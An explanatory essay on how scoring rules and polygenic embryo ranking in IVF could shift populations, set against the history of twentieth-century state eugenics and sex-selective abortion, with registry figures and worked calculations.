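# Algorithms as gatekeepers in reproductive medicine, and whether they could steer populations

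## IVF, embryo choice and the points where algorithms decide

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment in which clinicians fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer a resulting embryo to the womb. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and IVF now accounts for roughly 3% of births in the United States and Britain and nearly a tenth in Denmark. Clinics cannot treat everybody at once, and they usually have to choose one embryo from several. Doctors and embryologists used to make these choices by judgement alone, but many now rely on a formula, which may be a points table, a statistical model, image-analysis software or a genetic score.

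"Algorithm" here means any fixed procedure, whether worked out on paper or computed by a neural network, that turns facts about a patient or an embryo into a score or an answer. It acts as a gatekeeper when its output decides or strongly influences who receives treatment or which embryo gets the chance to become a child. Each choice concerns one family, but if thousands of clinics apply the same rule, the choices may together change the make-up of a whole generation. We call this population-level steering, whether or not anyone intended it.

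### From referral to birth

An IVF cycle begins with a referral, for most couples after a year or more of trying without a pregnancy. The clinic checks hormone levels, ovaries and sperm. Somebody then has to decide whether to treat now, wait or decline, and who pays. This is the first decision that a formula can make or shape, and the formula may be very simple. *Socioeconomic disparities in achieving a live birth after initiating ART treatment* (Uggerhøj, Skaaning and colleagues, 2026) describes the Danish rules for 1994 to 2017, under which the public system paid for up to three fresh IVF cycles towards a couple's first child if the woman was between 18 and 40. In Britain, the rule depends on where the patient lives. *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), the yearly statistics of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British clinics, puts the publicly funded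 share of IVF cycles at 54% in Scotland and 25% in England. Local health boards set the criteria in England, where the share ranges from 20% in the South West and East Midlands to 51% in the North East.

Even without algorithms, people who become parents through IVF are not a random sample of the population, and formal rules are only part of the reason. Uggerhøj and colleagues followed 68,738 Danish women from their first IVF treatment. After adjustment for age and origin, women in the top fifth of household income had live births at twice the rate of those in the bottom fifth. Women with more money and education were also more likely to continue treatment after a failed attempt.

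Once treatment starts, the patient injects hormones for about ten days so that several eggs ripen together. A doctor collects the eggs through a thin needle, guided by ultrasound. Laboratory staff add sperm to the eggs, or inject a single sperm into each one (a variant called ICSI, which official statistics usually count as IVF), and keep the embryos in an incubator. After five or six days, the surviving embryos are blastocysts, hollow balls of cells with an inner clump that can become the fetus and an outer layer that becomes the placenta. Clinics do most grading, biopsies and transfers at this stage.

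The number of eggs or embryos falls at every step of IVF. As an illustration, a patient in her early thirties might produce ten eggs, of which seven fertilise normally and three become usable blastocysts. These are round figures, not registry averages, and some patients end with eight blastocysts and others with none. The HFEA puts the 2024 birth rate per embryo transferred at 30% overall, 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8% for those aged 43 to 44. If each of the three blastocysts had a 38% chance of leading to a birth, and the patient transferred them one at a time until one did, her chance of having at least one baby would be 1 − 0.62³, or about 76%.

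Real cycles do worse than this, largely because many yield fewer embryos. OUH's *Fertilitetsklinikkens behandlingsresultater 2025* (2026), the results sheet of the fertility clinic at Odense University Hospital in Denmark, follows egg collections from 2024 through all later fresh and frozen transfers. Among patients aged 34 or under, 52% of 479 collections had led to a clinical pregnancy, compared with 30% at ages 35 to 39 and 25% at 40 to 42. Some patients still had frozen embryos (39% in the youngest group), so the final rates will be somewhat higher, though some of the pregnancies will have ended in miscarriage.

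Many patients therefore need more than one cycle. *Psychological aspects of infertility* estimates that, assuming a 20% birth rate per cycle, about half of couples are still without a child after three attempts and about a third after five. On that assumption, a funder's decision to stop at three cycles leaves about half of couples to either pay for more or go without a child.

The second decision, made in the laboratory, is which embryo looks most likely to implant. An embryologist grades each blastocyst by its size and the appearance of its cells. Software trained on past embryos with known outcomes can now do the same from photographs or time-lapse film. The order matters more than it once did because clinics have largely stopped transferring two or three embryos together. HFEA reports that 84% of British transfers in 2024 used a single embryo. In the United States, the figure for elective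 single transfer was about 79%, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's release *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). A patient with three good blastocysts who wants one child will probably have a child whichever embryo is transferred first, and the ranking then determines which of three possible siblings that child is.

The third decision, which embryo has the preferred genome, arises only if the clinic tests the embryos' DNA.

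### What the genetic tests look for

All the tests start from the same biopsy. Five to seven days after fertilisation, the laboratory removes a few cells from the outer layer of the blastocyst and analyses their DNA (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, 2024). The tests are together called preimplantation genetic testing, or PGT, and a letter after the abbreviation shows what the laboratory is looking for.

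PGT-A counts chromosomes. An embryo with an extra or missing chromosome usually fails to implant or miscarries, and clinics offer the test on the premise that avoiding such embryos shortens the time to pregnancy. PGT-M tests for a disease-causing variant in a single gene that the parents are known to carry. When both parents carry a variant for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting two faulty copies and therefore the disease. PGT-SR is for parents whose own chromosomes have swapped or inverted segments. Each test is for a specific fault with a fairly well understood consequence. An embryo usually either has the fault or lacks it, although the results are not infallible, and harmful variants in a gene such as *BRCA1* raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer without making it certain.

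Polygenic embryo screening, also called PGT-P or PES, scores embryos for traits influenced by many genetic variants. Heart disease, type 2 diabetes, schizophrenia and height all depend on hundreds or thousands of places in the genome, as well as on upbringing, environment and luck. Capalbo and colleagues contrast this with single-gene testing. The variants in a polygenic score are common, whereas those that cause single-gene diseases are rare. They mostly lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome and are usually markers near an unknown causal variant rather than the cause itself. Each one changes the risk very slightly, and the effects add up. Every embryo carries many of them, so the result is a position on a scale rather than the presence or absence of a single fault.

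A clinic with polygenic scores for a set of embryos still needs a rule for choosing among them. Capalbo and colleagues list several strategies: transfer the embryo with the lowest average risk across a set of diseases, weight some diseases more heavily than others, or exclude embryos at high risk and pick at random among the rest. These strategies can lead to different choices from the same set of embryos. In single-gene testing, the disease in the family largely determines the choice, but in polygenic screening somebody has to decide what counts as better and by how much.

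Moving from the older embryo tests to polygenic scoring takes little extra work. Some laboratories already run a "universal" test that reconstructs each embryo's whole genome from one biopsy and the parents' DNA, and they can calculate a polygenic score from the same data. Biopsy is routine in some countries. Spanish clinics genetically tested embryos in 22% of IVF cycles in 2023, mainly because of the mother's age, according to the *Registro Nacional de Actividad 2023* (2025), the national registry that the Spanish Fertility Society (SEF) runs with the health ministry.

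### How researchers build a polygenic score

The starting point is a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. Researchers collect DNA and health records, often from hundreds of thousands of people. They read each person's DNA at some 500,000 to a million places where people commonly differ by a single letter, and statistically infer millions more from neighbouring letters. They then test each place separately to see whether people with one version have the disease more often than people with the other. This gives an effect size for each place, the estimated change in risk per copy of that version, and a measure of how easily chance alone could produce the link.

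To build the score, researchers drop the variants with negligible evidence and those that merely duplicate a neighbour, and keep the rest with their effect sizes as weights. (Newer methods adjust the weights for the overlap between neighbours instead.) A person's score is the sum, over all the variants kept, of the number of risk copies carried (0, 1 or 2) times the weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

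In an invented score, three variants have weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Embryo A carries 1, 0 and 2 risk copies and scores 0.30. Embryo B carries 0, 2 and 1 and scores 0.25. Both have three risk copies, but B's are of variants with smaller weights, so B ranks as the safer embryo. Real scores use the same calculation with thousands of terms or more.

A high score indicates raised risk, not a diagnosis. Capalbo and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of people. If a score identifies a group at three times the average risk, 70% of that group will still never develop the disease. The scores are also less accurate in people of non-European ancestry, especially African ancestry, because most GWAS volunteers were of European ancestry.

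A GWAS partly detects family background. If a variant is more common in families that also smoke less or live in richer districts, it will appear protective in the data. This helps to predict differences between strangers, but sibling embryos share their parents and their future home, so this part of the score cannot distinguish between them. A score therefore tends to be less useful in the clinic than its accuracy in the general population suggests.

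### Objective, threshold and proxy

Three terms apply to all of these systems, from funding rules to genome rankings, and they can be defined with one invented case. A health service has two applicants for IVF. The first is 29 and has a 40% chance of a birth with treatment and a 30% chance without it over the same period. The second is 38 and has a 25% chance with treatment and a 5% chance without it.

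A scoring system's objective is the quantity it is built to raise or lower, and its threshold is the score at which the decision changes. Suppose a service wants as many births as possible per funded cycle, and a younger applicant scores 40 while an older one scores 25. With a threshold of 30, the service treats the younger applicant and refuses the older. If it instead wants births that would not have happened otherwise, their scores become 10 and 20, and a threshold of 15 reverses both decisions, although the medical facts are the same. A threshold also turns small differences into large ones, since an applicant at 29.9 on the first scale gets nothing and one at 30.1 gets a full cycle.

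A proxy is something a system measures in place of its objective, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The service might tune its formula on positive pregnancy tests, which arrive within weeks, rather than births. Miscarriage is more common at 38 than at 29, so the formula would overestimate the older applicant's chance of having a baby. The error would be unintended, and the service might not notice it for years if it never checked its predictions against births.

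### IVF's share of births

How much these algorithms could change a population depends first on how many births result from treatment at fertility clinics. Press figures conflict, often because some cover only IVF and others include insemination, so the figures below are based on registries and official birth counts.

| Country | Year | Share of births | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
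| United States | 2024 | about 2.8% | IVF | ASRM |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | 3.2% | IVF (preliminary) | HFEA |
| Denmark | 2022 | 9.5% | IVF, including ICSI | Uggerhøj and colleagues |
| Spain | 2023 | 10% | IVF and insemination together | SEF |

IVF babies made up about 2.8% of US births in 2024, a share calculated from two counts. Member clinics of the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology reported 100,158 IVF babies, and HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025) gives the official count of all births as 3,628,934. The society's own published share for 2023 was 2.6%, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025). Denmark's share is 13.0%, but that figure includes all forms of medically assisted conception.

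Spain's figures need more careful interpretation. SEF's *Registro Nacional de Actividad 2022* (2024) put the share of births at 12% for 39,546 babies, and a year later the registry gave 10% for almost the same number, 39,555. About a fifth of the babies were born abroad to foreign patients, and leaving them out would account for the drop. The registry's announcements give no share for IVF alone, which must be somewhat under 10%.

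### Share times shift

Two numbers determine how far selection moves a population's average for a trait. They are *p*, the share of all births that pass through a gate, and *d*, the average difference that selection makes to the trait in those births. The other births, a share of 1 − *p*, stay at the old average, *m*. The new population average is (1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × (*m* + *d*), which simplifies to *m* + *p* × *d*.

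For a choice among embryos, *d* is the difference in the trait between the children born and the children the same parents would have had without the ranking. It depends on the number of embryos and how well the score predicts the trait. If the score is inflated, *d* is smaller than the gap in scores suggests. An access rule adds births, so *d* is the difference between the average for the children it adds and the average for everyone else.

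Suppose, for illustration, that embryo ranking made each selected child 2 centimetres taller on average, and that every IVF patient used it. The average height of the generation would rise by about 0.6 of a millimetre in Britain (0.032 × 2 centimetres) and by 1.9 millimetres in Denmark. If only one British IVF birth in ten involved the ranking, the rise in Britain would be 0.06 of a millimetre. A large effect on a population requires a large share of births involving selection (*p*), a large average change per selected child (*d*) or both, and at present *p* is small almost everywhere.

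The formula also assumes that all parents select in the same direction. If half chose the tallest embryo and half the shortest, *d* would average zero however many took part. If three quarters chose the tallest and a quarter the shortest, half the effect would remain, or 0.3 millimetres in the British case. When parents choose independently, their different preferences will partly cancel out. A national funding rule or a software vendor's default ranking removes much of that cancelling because it applies one objective to every patient it covers.

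## State eugenics in the twentieth century

Governments tried to steer births by a shared rule long before IVF existed. Between 1907 and the 1970s, authorities in the United States, Germany and Sweden alone sterilised about half a million people, most because doctors or officials classed them as likely to have defective children. The officials relied on test scores, diagnoses and family trees, which courts and many leading geneticists took for science.

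The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He defined it as "the science of improving stock" (quoted in Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*), including any influence that gave the "more suitable" strains of people a better chance of prevailing over the rest. Galton had found that parents and children resembled each other in height and, he believed, in mental ability. Eugenicists who followed this reasoning wanted able people to marry each other and have more children (later called positive eugenics). Most eugenic laws of the twentieth century instead stopped people from having children (negative eugenics).

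Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which biologists rediscovered in 1900, seemed to supply eugenics with a mechanism. A recessive trait appears only in someone who inherits two copies of a gene variant, one from each parent. People with one copy are healthy carriers. The American psychologist Henry Goddard published family trees meant to show that "feeble-mindedness", a loose term for low intelligence, was recessive. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026), later scholars found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's research. By then, the research had influenced a generation of geneticists and lawmakers.

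### Laughlin's model law

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. Other states followed, but their courts struck down many of the laws, and officials rarely used the rest. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State, set out to write a law that courts would uphold. Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* dates his first version to 1914. Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* reproduces the full text of the 1922 version.

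Like the funding formula in the previous section, Laughlin's law had an objective, a proxy and a threshold. The objective was to reduce the number of "socially inadequate" people, those who chronically failed to support themselves as useful members of society. The proxy was membership in any of ten classes. Some were medical, such as the epileptic, the blind and the deaf. Others were the "criminalistic" and the "dependent", which included orphans, tramps and paupers. A person crossed the threshold if at least a quarter of their possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or if at least half would carry the genes for it without showing them. A "State Eugenicist" would investigate suspects and could make arrests, and a judge or a jury of six would decide each case.

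Laughlin defined the ten classes "regardless of etiology" (whatever the cause), although the case for sterilisation depended on the cause being hereditary. He had epilepsy, which put him in one of the classes. The second half of the threshold was also broad enough to include healthy carriers of a recessive variant, who pass it on to half of their children on average. The geneticist Lionel Penrose later estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect (Penrose, 1946).

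### Intelligence tests and the "feeble-minded"

Feeble-mindedness was the most important class in practice, and it was measured with intelligence tests. An adult who could do the tasks that an average nine-year-old could do, but no harder ones, had a "mental age" of nine. *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (Gould, 1984) gives the official grades of the time: "imbeciles" had a mental age of six to nine, "idiots" scored lower and "morons" higher. These were technical terms that later became insults. The tests seemed to show that a very large number of feeble-minded people had gone unnoticed. *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* (Duggan, 1915), an admiring review of one of Goddard's books, repeated the claim that 2% of all schoolchildren were morons.

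Some of the sharpest early criticism came from the Galton Laboratory in London. In 1913, David Heron accused the Eugenics Record Office of "fallacious methods of reasoning" (Cain's summary of *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*). A year later, Karl Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm used test results to argue that mental defect shaded continuously into normal ability and was not a separate Mendelian trait (Cain's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*). If they were right, the testers had chosen where to draw the line between a moron and a slow but normal adult. Both objections were in print ten years before Virginia passed its sterilisation law.

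### Buck v. Bell

Virginia based its 1924 sterilization law on Laughlin's model but limited it to people in state institutions. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, wanted a court to approve the law before he operated under it. He chose Carrie Buck for the test case from the sixteen inmates on his first list.

Buck was seventeen when a court in Charlottesville committed her to the Colony, where her mother, Emma, was already an inmate. She was pregnant, and said her foster parents' nephew had raped her. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, the foster parents took the pregnancy as proof that she was promiscuous, and therefore feeble-minded. Gould read the record of the commitment hearing and found it cursory and contradictory. Carrie was not given an intelligence test until later, when the Colony needed evidence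 for the trial.

Laughlin then reported mental ages of nine for Carrie and seven years and eleven months for Emma. Carrie's score put her at the top of the imbecile range, and Priddy called her a "middle grade moron" at the trial. To show that the condition was hereditary, the Colony also needed evidence about Carrie's daughter, Vivian, who was about seven months old. A social worker testified that the baby had a look that was "not quite normal", but conceded that knowing the mother might have prejudiced her. *Constitutional Faces* (Blackman, 2014) also quotes the eugenics researcher Arthur Estabrook, who told the court that he had given Vivian the "regular mental test" for a six-month-old and judged her below average. His testimony adds a little to the evidence against the child, which Gould thought consisted only of the social worker's remarks.

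Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, a former member of the Colony's board and a supporter of sterilisation, called no witnesses. The US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. In the majority opinion, *Buck v. Bell (May 2, 1927)*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes describes the procedure at length: notice to the patient, a guardian, a hearing and several rights of appeal. He compared sterilisation with compulsory vaccination and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He had accepted the lower court's findings about the Buck family without testing them.

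Later research contradicted the findings about all three. The legal historian Paul Lombardo met Buck when she was old and told Gould that she read a newspaper every day and helped a friend with crosswords. Mental health professionals who examined her found neither mental illness nor intellectual disability. With Lombardo's help, Gould obtained Vivian's school reports. She mostly got Bs and Cs and made the honour roll in April 1931, though she failed mathematics and spelling one term and had to repeat part of a year. She died of an intestinal illness at eight. Much less evidence survives about Emma, but Gould saw no better reason to think she was disabled.

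The Colony sterilised Buck in October 1927. Undark's *In the Letters of an 'Imbecile,' the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017) describes her repeated letters asking for release. She instead became the ward of a couple who employed her as a live-in servant, and was formally discharged in 1930. Her sister Doris was also sterilised, after being told she was having an appendix operation, and learned only in old age why she had never conceived. Virginia kept the law until 1974, and the Supreme Court has never overturned the decision.

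### Germany's Hereditary Health Courts

A draft German sterilisation law of 1932 also drew on Laughlin's work, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, and the Nazi government issued a compulsory sterilisation law in July 1933, six months after taking power. The translation in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Laws* (1933) lists the conditions as congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, manic depression, epilepsy, Huntington's disease, hereditary blindness, hereditary deafness and serious inherited malformations. Chronic alcoholism was a further ground. *History of Eugenics in Otorhinolaryngology* notes that the malformations included severe cleft lip and palate.

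A case usually began with a petition from a public health doctor or the head of a hospital, asylum or prison, although people could also apply for themselves. The petition went to a Hereditary Health Court, where a judge sat in private with two doctors. Eugenical News' *Eugenical Sterilization in Germany*, an American translation of the statute with commentary, shows how the court reached its verdict. Medical witnesses had to testify despite their duty of confidentiality. The three members weighed the evidence by their "free conviction", without fixed rules of proof, and decided by majority vote. They had to sign a written judgment giving reasons and send it to the person concerned. An appeal went to a higher court, whose decision was final. The police could then take the person to the operation by force.

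Many of the cases concerned people alleged to be feeble-minded. Doctors examined them with a standard questionnaire that included sums and general knowledge questions, such as who Luther and Bismarck were, so it partly tested their schooling. The courts ordered sterilisation in most of the cases they heard.

The procedure had formal safeguards (a panel, written reasons and a right of appeal), but the court did not examine whether the listed conditions were hereditary. The statute required the court to regard anyone with a listed diagnosis as hereditarily ill, so the judges had to decide only whether the diagnosis was correct. The evidence for this rule was weak. Ernst Rüdin, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the official commentary on the law, had earlier tested whether schizophrenia was a simple recessive condition. *'Almost nothing is firmly established'* reports that 5% of the children in the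 families Rüdin studied had the diagnosis, compared with the 25% that the theory predicted, and that Rüdin did not change his views.

### How many people

German courts ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people by the end of the Second World War, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933). That was roughly 0.6% of the 1933 population. Most of the orders came before the war because the government largely suspended the programme in 1939.

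Estimates of how many people American states sterilised range from over 64,000, in Wellerstein's account, to almost 70,000, in Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*. Thirty-one states took part, and California alone accounted for about 20,000. The Supreme Court's approval in 1927 led to more sterilisations. States had sterilised 8,515 people in the twenty years before the ruling, and they sterilised almost 28,000 in the next ten.

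*Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* records that a Swedish law in force from 1935 to 1975 allowed sterilisation on medical advice without the patient's consent. A government inquiry that reported in 2000 put the total at about 63,000 people, close to 1% of the population, although this includes many women who wanted the operation as birth control. The inquiry estimated that about 21,000 people were forcibly sterilised. Others signed a consent form because an institution would not otherwise release them, or because a doctor made sterilisation a condition for an abortion.

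### What sterilisation could do to a recessive gene

If feeble-mindedness really had been a simple recessive trait, the effect of sterilising everyone who showed it would have followed from a rule called Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. If a fraction *q* of the copies of a gene are the harmful variant and *p* = 1 − *q* are normal, and people choose partners at random with respect to that gene, then *p*² of the population have two normal copies, 2*pq* are healthy carriers and *q*² have the condition. *Century of Hardy–Weinberg Equilibrium* sets out the assumptions behind the rule.

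If nobody with the condition has children, the parents of the next generation are the *p*² and the 2*pq*. Only the carriers have the harmful variant, in half of their copies, so its new frequency is

*q*₁ = *pq* / (*p*² + 2*pq*) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Turning this upside down gives 1/*q*₁ = 1/*q* + 1. Each generation adds one to the reciprocal, so after *n* generations

*q*ₙ = *q* / (1 + *nq*)

To halve a frequency of 0.01, the reciprocal has to go from 100 to 200, which takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Over that time, the condition would fall from 1 birth in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000. Progress is slow because, at a frequency of 0.01, the people being sterilised have only 1% of the harmful copies, and healthy carriers have the other 99%.

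In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy, calculated how long it would take to reduce feeble-mindedness by preventing affected people from having children. Starting from an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded, he found that reaching 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years. (The formula gives 298 generations.) Opponents of eugenics cited this result, but Punnett was a eugenicist and drew a different conclusion. As Aylward and colleagues explain, he wanted scientists to find a way to identify carriers so that society could restrict their reproduction too.

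Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics and a lifelong eugenicist, replied in 1924. He calculated that if 1% of people had the condition, preventing them all from having children would reduce the number of cases by 17% in one generation and by over 40% in three. For Punnett's figure of 3 in 1,000, he calculated a reduction of over 11% in the first generation, slightly more than the formula gives.

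| People with the condition | Frequency of the variant (*q*) | Share of copies in affected people | Fall in cases after one generation | Generations to halve *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 10% | 17% | 10 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.055 | 5.5% | 10% | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 100 |

Punnett and Fisher agreed on the mathematics but asked different questions. Punnett asked how long it would take to nearly eliminate a condition, which is always slow, while Fisher asked about the first few generations, when a common condition declines fastest. Fisher's percentages depended on the condition being far more common than almost any real recessive disease. Fisher also doubted that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness, and argued that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other. Such marriages would concentrate the harmful gene copies in affected people and make sterilisation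 more effective, but the evidence for this marriage pattern came from Goddard.

The Eugenics Society in London printed thousands of copies of Fisher's paper for its campaign to legalise voluntary sterilisation. Parliament rejected the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. *Defective data* recounts that in 1930 Frank Gill, who ran an asylum in Lancashire, objected that very few of the parents of 2,500 inmates at one institution were certifiable themselves, so no sterilisation law could have prevented most of those births. In 1938, Penrose's survey of patients at Colchester traced mental disability to many different genetic and environmental causes. This undermined both Punnett's and Fisher's calculations, which did not apply to a condition that wasn't caused by a single gene.

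The result holds only for recessive traits. If one copy of a variant is enough to cause a disease early in life, sterilising everyone affected would remove almost all the copies in a generation, leaving mainly new mutations. The calculation is different again for traits that depend on many genes. Support for eugenics continued even among scientists who knew how slowly sterilisation would reduce recessive traits. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes that most geneticists familiar with the calculations still thought affected people should not have children.

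### Singapore's Graduate Mothers' Scheme

Fisher worried mainly that the professional classes were having fewer children than everybody else. He proposed a family allowance that would rise with income. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, revived the worry in a speech in August 1983. He argued that the country's talent would shrink, because intelligence was mostly inherited and women with degrees were marrying late or not at all and having too few children.

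Singapore's government responded in 1984 with incentives. The Graduate Mothers' Scheme gave children priority for places at sought-after primary schools if their mother was a graduate with at least three children. A separate measure offered poor women with little schooling 10,000 Singapore dollars if they agreed to be sterilised after their first or second child. The state also set up a matchmaking agency for graduates.

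The school rule was very unpopular, even with many of the graduates it favoured, and other parents saw their children pushed down the queue. At the general election in December 1984, the ruling party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points, which commentators partly blamed on the scheme. A new education minister, Tony Tan, withdrew the rule in 1985. It had lasted little more than a year, too short to have any measurable effect on heredity, and unlike a sterilisation it was easy to undo.

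A mother's degree was a poor proxy for her genes, since few women of that generation had the chance to go to university. Penrose had argued in 1949 that a slightly better environment could outweigh, within a generation, any genetic effect of one class having more children than another. Bodmer and colleagues add that later data did not support Fisher's belief in a simple link between lower IQ and larger families.

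### What was wrong with the programmes

Coercion is the most obvious fault, and a more accurate test would not have removed it. Huntington's disease was on the German list, and each child of a parent with the disease has a one in two chance of inheriting it. A court could be right about the genetics of Huntington's and still order someone to be sterilised against their will.

Bad measurement was a separate failure. Better tests and an honest defence lawyer would probably have saved Carrie Buck, but they would have left the law in place for the next inmate. Even perfect measurement would not have helped the people Laughlin listed as tramps or paupers, because an official can identify a pauper quite reliably. The fault there lay in treating poverty as a hereditary defect. Laughlin opened his family history of the Bucks by placing them in the "shiftless, ignorant and worthless class" of Southern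 whites. Gould concluded that Buck's case had always been about sexual morality and class.

The aim is harder to judge. Penrose doubted that any group of experts could say which traits were desirable, because a trait that is harmful in one environment may be useful in another. J. B. S. Haldane, a Marxist geneticist who attacked the movement's class prejudice, still believed in a socially responsible eugenics, as did many others on the left. Twenty-three leading geneticists signed a manifesto in 1939 on improving the world's population genetically, and argued that this required much greater economic equality. Ordinary medicine also aims to reduce inherited disease, but the eugenic programmes went further and treated a person's children as a burden or a benefit to the nation, which is how Holmes defended sterilisation.

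### Whether embryo selection is eugenics

The dispute over the word "eugenics" depends on which of these faults defined it. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, applies it to companies that rank IVF embryos. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, advertises with the slogan "Have your best baby" and shows a sample embryo profile with predicted height and IQ. Ball does not object to parents screening for a serious single-gene disease, but does object to selling a ranking of children by general desirability, which parents may come to feel morally obliged to follow. Some philosophers do argue for a duty to select the best child. Ball also cites a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that describes leaving the matter to the market as a policy choice that lets companies shape reproduction.

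The best argument for calling embryo selection eugenics is that historical eugenics was not always coercive. Galton's definition did not mention force, his followers encouraged marriages, Fisher proposed allowances, and Singapore offered school places. If all of these were eugenics, embryo selection is not exempt simply because no one is coerced.

The best reply, made by Bodmer and colleagues, is that parents who use genetic tests today choose for their own sake and their children's, and "not for the overall benefits to society". A couple who pick the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes are not trying to improve the national stock, and no official has told them what to prefer. On this account, calling them eugenicists groups them with Priddy and Rüdin for a decision that resembles other medical choices. Some supporters of parental choice accept the word anyway. The philosopher Nicholas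 Agar defends what he calls "liberal eugenics", in which the state stays neutral and parents decide.

The argument from purpose is persuasive for a couple, who are thinking of their own child. It is weaker for a government that subsidises a particular embryo ranking to save on health care, or for a company that promotes one as a way to improve humanity, because both have a population in mind. The argument also considers only intentions, and people can change a population without intending to. Parents in several Asian countries who aborted female fetuses only wanted a son, but together they changed the sex ratio of a generation.

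## Private choices that changed who was born

Women normally have about 105 boys for every 100 girls. In South Korea in 1990, the number was 116.5, three years after the government banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus. Parents there, and in China and India, were using ultrasound, which can show a fetus's sex by about the middle of pregnancy, and some then aborted girls, though nobody had ordered them to have sons.

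### Ultrasound and missing girls

*Missing Girls in India* dates the country's first suitable ultrasound machines to the late 1970s. They became more common in the 1980s, and reports of sex-selective abortion in the big cities followed soon after. Before then, parents who wanted a son could only keep having children until they had one. This made some families larger but did not change the sex ratio at birth, because each pregnancy had the same odds of producing a boy.

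Smaller families gave more parents a reason to select for sons. If the chance of a boy is 51.5% at each birth, between 5% and 6% of couples with four children have no son, compared with almost a quarter of couples with two children and nearly half of those with one. *"Unmatched" From Skewed Births to a Structural Surplus of Grooms* (2026) reports that sex selection intensified in several Indian regions as birth rates fell. In China, the state limited most couples to one or two children, so the choice was never wholly private. *The Dynamics of Son Preference, Technology Diffusion, and Fertility Decline* (Kashyap and Villavicencio, 2016) treats the three forces in its title as joint causes of skewed sex ratios at birth, and notes that the ratios usually rose within a decade or less.

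| Year | South Korea | China | India (children under seven, a year later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 (India 1981) | 106.8 | 107.6 | 104.0 |
| 1990 | 116.5 | 111.5 | 105.8 |
| 2000 | 110.1 | 119.9 | 107.9 |
| 2010 | 106.9 | 121.2 | 108.8 |
| 2020 | 105 | 111.3 | no census |

All figures are boys per 100 girls. The Korean figures come from birth counts in Cho (2025), *The Estimation of the Number of Aborted Girls in South Korea*, and the Chinese figures come from censuses reported in Mei and Jiang (2021), *Overestimated SRB and Missing Girls in China*. India's census figures cover young children rather than births, so they also reflect early deaths among girls.

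Demographers estimate the number of missing girls from the number of boys:

missing girls = boys born / natural ratio − girls born

Korean women had 349,617 boys in 1990. At a natural ratio of 1.06 boys per girl, they should also have had 329,827 girls, but they had 300,121, which is 29,706 (9%) fewer than expected. Cho puts the total shortfall from 1981 to 2010 at about 340,000 girls, but this depends heavily on the assumed natural ratio. It would be 430,000 at 1.05 and 250,000 at 1.07. Poor diet or disease can also shift the ratio, but they should affect first births too, and the ratio among first-born Korean children stayed mostly normal. Astrology probably contributed to the 1990 peak, since it was a Year of the White Horse, which many Koreans considered a bad year to have a girl.

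Few parents have to select for a ratio to move this far. Chao, in *Calculating Missing Female Births*, imagines 100 families who each have one child. Most accept either sex, but a fraction θ abort every girl until they have a boy. The share of boys is then

0.515 × (1 − θ) + θ

A ratio of 120 means 54.5% of babies are boys, which requires a θ of only 6.4%. For South Korea's peak of 116.5, the same equation gives just under 5%. In the "share times shift" formula, *p* is small but *d* is very large, because selection raises a family's chance of a boy from about half to near certainty. Nearly all the families who select also want boys, so their choices do not cancel out.

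*Systematic assessment of the sex ratio at birth for all countries* (Chao, Gerland and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 45.0 million girls were missing from births worldwide between 1970 and 2017, with an uncertainty range of 36.4 to 54.8 million. China accounts for 23.1 million and India for 20.7 million. Some calculations use total births instead of male births as their baseline and find only about half as many missing girls, because they ignore the fall in total births caused by sex-selective abortions. The United Nations figure of 142.6 million for 1970 to 2020 also includes girls and women who died of neglect, according to Pew Research Center.

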